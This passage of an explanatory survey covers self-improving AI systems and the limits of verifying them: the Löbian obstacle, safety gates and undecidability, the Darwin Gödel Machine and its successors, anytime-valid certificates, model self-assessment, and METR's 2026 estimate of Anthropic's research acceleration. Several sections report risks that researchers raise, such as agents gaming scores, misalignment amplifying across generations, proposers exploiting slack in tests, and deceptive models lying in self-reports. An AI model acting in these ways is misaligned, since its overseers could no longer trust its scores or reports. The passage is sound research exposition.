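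Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem matters little to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some changes are easy to prove useful, such as one that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. Schmidhuber adds that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all later rewrites it affects. The Löbian obstacle suggests that such proofs may be hard to find if the new version keeps an equally strong proof searcher.

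### Gates that may make a few mistakes

Most builders would accept a gate that is right about nearly all the changes it checks. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows that such a gate can face a different limit. In the paper's model, the gate judges random changes by a few measured features, and safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features. The builder wants the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change, added up over the whole run, to stay within a fixed budget. The longer the run, the stricter the gate has to be, and the more safe changes it rejects.

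Suppose the features combine into a single number that follows a bell curve for each group, with safe changes averaging one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. If a total budget of 1 is spread evenly over a million proposals, the gate may accept an unsafe change with a probability of at most one in a million. Its threshold must then be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, which is 3.75 above the average safe one. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high, so the gate would accept about 87 proposals even if all million were safe. With the same budget and only 100 proposals, all of them safe, it could accept about 9.

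Scrivens also describes a gate that avoids this limit. It starts from a version that the builder has shown to be safe with a margin m. If moving the system's parameters by a distance d changes its behaviour by at most L × d, every version less than m/L away is also safe. The gate accepts only those versions.

The distance check is itself a rule for sorting changes into two classes, although Scrivens takes its success to show that verification can do what classification cannot. It succeeds because it uses the full set of parameters, where some regions contain only safe versions. In the overlapping features, safe and unsafe changes are mixed everywhere. The theorem therefore applies to gates that discard too much information. The distance check can recognize that a change is safe, but not that it is an improvement, and it can't approve changes beyond the allowed distance without a new safety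 check. Scrivens's test on GPT-2, a small language model, used an estimate of L rather than a proven bound.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that learning theory's usual guarantees that a system can learn from a sample still hold after an agent modifies itself only if the models it can turn itself into have limited capacity. Capacity measures the variety of patterns a family of models can fit. The paper proposes a check that accepts a change only if it improves a validation score by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap.

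Given these results, Moser and colleagues' theorem partly passes the recurrence test. Limits recur when the builder tolerates a few errors, but they depend on measurable quantities, such as the overlap between safe and unsafe changes and the length of the run.

### Can a program check that an AI is harmless?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that no procedure can always tell whether a program is harmful. The proof uses a program that runs a second program and then harms people if, and only if, the second one stops. A procedure that could always recognize harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

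The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. This is the quantifier test, but it isn't enough by itself to answer Alfonseca and colleagues, who also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. If so, checking that one machine for every input is as hard as checking every program. CSER's better reply is that builders could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. That would make the AI less useful, since much of the usefulness of today's AI agents comes from writing and running code.

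Alfonseca and colleagues concede that their result excludes only a single algorithm that works in every case. Particular cases can still be solved, as one of their own examples shows. The *busy beaver* problem is to find how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. No algorithm solves it for every size, and they noted that about 40 of the simple machines with five internal states remained unresolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They enumerated 181,385,789 machines and determined whether each one halts, with a proof in the proof assistant Coq. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

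Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. An agent that calls a network in a loop may not halt, but a limit on its number of steps can stop it. One could then, in principle, check every possible input, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 bits.

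Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that judges each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The filter's guarantee is only as good as its judge, and somebody has to write a program that recognizes harm. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that comes from a series of individually acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but doesn't make the system aligned.

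In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that this works only for one finite system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety condition holds in finite systems of every size, and a self-modifying system might become any of them. This objection is weak by the quantifier test, because a gate only has to check the next version, and a cap on size leaves finitely many versions. Gumbau Mezquita also points out that checking even one finite system can take an impossibly long time, which matters more for builders.

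Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, for a broad class of update rules, no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. The paper's example contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update removes its outputs for all inputs except 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so a checker that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The claim holds for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and the updated version first runs the old program on input 1 and outputs 0 only if that run stops. Predicting whether the updated program is safe then requires solving the halting problem.

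## How AI systems that modify themselves decide what to keep

Several AI systems built since 2024 rewrite parts of themselves, and some take their names from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. That design changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The newer systems make the change without a proof, test the result and use the score to help decide what to do next.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

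The best-documented of these systems, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), improves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus the program around it, which gives the model instructions and tools and organizes its work. The system lets agents rewrite this program but doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Each run started with one simple agent that could execute commands and edit files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

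1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many offspring lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

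Over a run, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as letting agents view part of a file instead of all of it, and having them make several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

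Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every change, and progress soon tapered off, which shows that the improved agents were better at improving agents. In the other, the system always built on its latest version instead of drawing on an archive, and one bad change made later progress harder. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that line.

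Löb's theorem does not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the system meets only one of the assumptions behind the Löbian obstacle, that the parent cannot foresee what its successor will do. Zhang and colleagues note, for example, that a new testing tool might help one agent and confuse another. But the agents have no formal theory and need no proof before they act. They also don't approve their own successors, because a fixed outer program that they can't edit manages the archive.

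The theorems about gates fit better. Every test run has a strict time limit, so the system measures a bounded score, which can rise while the true score falls. Zhang and colleagues also assume that agents that do better on coding benchmarks are better at modifying themselves, which they call a key assumption. The first reduced version supports this for one kind of task over 80 rounds, but nothing guarantees it for longer runs or for agents that do other work.

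### Gains that shrink on a larger test

A single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so most agents get only a short test. Agents start with 10 tasks, and the ones that can still edit code get 50 more. Only the most promising SWE-bench agents go on to 200.

On a short test, an agent can get the highest score by luck. Suppose that all 80 new agents were no better than the original and that each had an independent 20% chance of solving any given task. On 60 tasks, their scores would typically vary by about 5 percentage points, and the best of the 80 would probably solve about a third. If the search picked the agent with the highest score, it would appear to have found a large improvement when there was none.

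Something similar happened on Polyglot, though on a smaller scale. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on the whole benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points, almost a third smaller. The difference could be due to luck or to changes that suited those 50 tasks in particular.

Most of the gain was real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Its new program also raised other models' scores on SWE-bench, from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original, a difference that could be due to chance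 on a test of 200 tasks.

Adding more of the same tasks would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments and found no sign of harmful behaviour. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a stricter acceptance test, notes that the builders of such systems list score gaming as an unsolved problem.

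### Descendants and relatives

Later systems loosen different parts of this design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This directly addresses the key assumption above, since an agent can be good at tasks but poor at producing better agents. But judging a clade takes many more tests than judging one agent, and the result is an estimate because some descendants don't exist yet.

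Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the changes, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this is attractive because a fixed, human-written improvement procedure limits what the agent can become. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. It divides this process into separate periods so that the standard doesn't change during a comparison. If the evaluator can change, though, a rising score may mean only that the test has become easier.

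*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that can rewrite their workflow, their tools and the logic that adapts them, but can't change the Lean checker or the code that keeps score. A theorem counts as solved only if Lean accepts the proof. As with Milawa, a fixed checker protects the results, but these agents can change in ways that nobody has verified. Checking each proof doesn't show whether a modified agent will find more proofs.

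Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same cycle of proposing and testing changes to improve programs for mathematics and computing. It mostly improves software other than itself, although some of that software helps train the models it runs on.

| System | What changes | What proposes the change | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The agent itself | Ability to edit code, then test scores |
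| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's program | The agent itself | Estimated performance of its descendants |
| Hyperagents | The program and the procedure for changing it | The agent itself | Test scores |
| Lean proof agents | Workflow, tools and adaptation logic | The agent itself | Proofs that Lean accepts |
| AlphaEvolve | Other programs | Language models | Automatic scoring |

None of the five meets the assumption that an agent acts only after proving that its successor is safe. Even the Lean agents, which use proof in their tasks, don't use it to check their changes to themselves.

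### Certificates in place of proofs

A builder who gives up proof can still limit how often the gate that accepts or rejects changes makes a mistake. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for changes from their confirmation. The search can use any method, but confirmation requires enough evidence to keep the risk of error across the whole series of changes within a set limit.

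Several systems from 2026 use *anytime-valid* tests, which stay reliable even if the gate checks the results after every task and can stop at any point. For example, suppose a gate runs the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen tasks and ignores any task on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, on each remaining task, bets half of its current balance on the new version at even odds. It accepts the change only if the balance reaches $20, which eight wins in a row would achieve. If the new version is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining task, so the bets make no profit on average. The chance of ever reaching $20, and so of wrongly accepting the change, is then at most 1 in 20.

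If the same 5% has to cover a million proposals, each one's share is one in 20 million, so the money has to reach $20 million. This takes only 42 wins in a row, because the money grows exponentially. Scrivens's gate rejected so many safe changes because it judged each from a fixed set of measurements. A gate that can keep testing can avoid that limit, but it needs more tests.

Small improvements can take many tasks to confirm. If the new version wins 60% of the tasks on which the two versions differ, the gate should make smaller bets, and would need about 150 such tasks for a single change and about 830 if the budget covers a million changes. The largest test in the Darwin Gödel Machine had 200 tasks in total. Reusing tasks doesn't help much, because a search that already has the results can fit its proposals to them.

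In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), a frozen model proposes edits to the program that surrounds it, such as changing how many steps it may take. Each edit gets a smaller share of the budget than the one before. The gate also corrects for differences between the situations an edited agent meets and those it was tested in, and it rejects the edit when the result is uncertain. The statistical parts are well established, but according to the paper, nobody has proved the combination safe when the model proposing the edits can exploit slack in the test.

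The distinction between the bounded and true scores also applies here. Wu and colleagues certify improvement only on a specified evaluation. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the measured reward and the ideal utility as different quantities, and requires an additional condition for a guarantee about one to apply to the other. Statistics can't supply that condition, so a builder has to do so by choosing tests that measure what matters.

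### How well do models judge themselves?

A gate may also be a language model that grades proposals, often the same model that wrote them. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine came to use a model this way to choose among several attempts at a task. Self-trust then depends on how often the model judges its own work correctly, not on what a theory can prove.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments on this and finds mixed results. Larger models are better at estimating whether their answers are correct, and Steyvers and Peters reported in 2025 that models' stated confidence is often well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They attributed this to statistical regularities in text rather than to models actually monitoring their own reasoning.

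Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models have inside information about themselves. Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could predict its own behaviour in new cases more accurately than a second model trained to predict it. In another 2025 study, Song and colleagues compared what 21 models said about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to them. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its general similarity to other models. Models also judged their own *temperature* (the setting that controls how random their output is) no better than another model's.

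This dispute matters less for a gate than it may seem. In the register example, how the successor knew the answer made no difference as long as it was right often enough, and a builder can measure calibration from outside the model. But a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can be badly calibrated on proposals unlike any it has seen, and a self-modifying system will often need to judge such proposals.

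According to the same review, Lu and colleagues observed in 2025 that reflection sometimes reinforced a model's mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them. *PACE* cites earlier evidence that models can make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback.

Another problem is that language models can favour their own writing when they act as graders. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models can tell their own writing from that of people and other models better than chance, and that the better they are at this, the stronger their bias. This would distort a comparison between a model's proposal and somebody else's. It would do less harm when every candidate comes from the same model, since all of them benefit. The bigger danger then is that the grader approves mistakes it would have made itself.

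A model's reports about its own behaviour can still be useful. Vaugrante and colleagues found in 2026 that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings closely tracked what the models did. They warned against relying on self-reports alone, because a deceptive model could lie.

### Does self-improvement need an accurate self-model?

Methods in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers often level off after a few rounds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think poor self-knowledge may explain this. Under the *introspection threshold* they proposed in July 2026, a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete model of how it works.

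The idea comes from von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He argued that machines below some critical level of complexity can build only simpler ones, much as an agent limited by the Löbian obstacle can approve only successors with weaker theories. Machines above that level can build others that are as complex as themselves or more so. His design had a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller. Given a description of all three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself and attaches a copy of the description.

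Zhang, Yuan and Zhang replace the constructor with a simulator. Kleene's recursion theorem, which produced the program that defeats a perfect gate, also guarantees that some program can simulate its own code for up to T steps. With one part added to evaluate the simulation and another to change the code, the program can modify itself based on its predicted behaviour. Conversely, they prove that in their formal model, a self-contained program that can deliberately turn itself into any other program must contain a full description of itself and a way to interpret it.

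The necessity result does badly on the goal test because it is about a system that can reach every possible program, while a builder only wants the system to reach some better version. A system that has a full description of itself also can't necessarily predict which changes will help. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read all of their own code but still had to run tests to find out which changes helped. They more than doubled their SWE-bench score this way, but humans designed the tests, which the proposal counts as outside help.

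The empirical support is also indirect. Today's agents can read the program around the model but not the model itself, which has far too many weights to take in at once, and self-improvement often levels off. But these two facts may be unrelated. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe another cause, *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety, and they say it would affect even a system with a perfect self-model. They present the threshold as a conjecture, have no measure of complexity to locate it, and don't claim that crossing it would guarantee progress. Whether a change is an improvement also remains undecidable in their framework. A self-model might help a system propose better changes, but someone or something would still have to check them.

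### A laboratory that speeds itself up

Unlike a model acting alone, an AI company has the weights and the training code, can train a successor from scratch, and employs people to judge the result. The company and its models together form a self-modifying system in which AI does a growing share of the work.

From August to October 2026, the AI evaluation group METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

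The published estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore check the index better than they can check its explanation.

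If overall AI progress has doubled in speed, the research itself must have sped up much more, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If methods used to account for between half and two thirds of it and computing power grew as before, methods must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, the labour speed-up is roughly the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that labour has sped up 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The model is very simple, and Cotra considers much higher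 or lower figures plausible.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation plausibly explains the increase. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document from the previous day, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

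METR, an outside reviewer, had already raised the question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A company assessing its own acceleration faces some of the same difficulties as a model grading its own work, and an outside reviewer helps only to the extent that it can see and publish the evidence.

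None of this contradicts the Löbian obstacle, because AI companies do not require a proof before they adopt a new model. It does show that people and models can improve AI quickly by relying on tests instead of proofs. It is much weaker evidence that each new model keeps the goals its builders intended. The index measures success on well-specified tasks, so it could keep rising while qualities outside the benchmarks got worse, as in the proved examples of drift. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports, from METR's evaluations of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.
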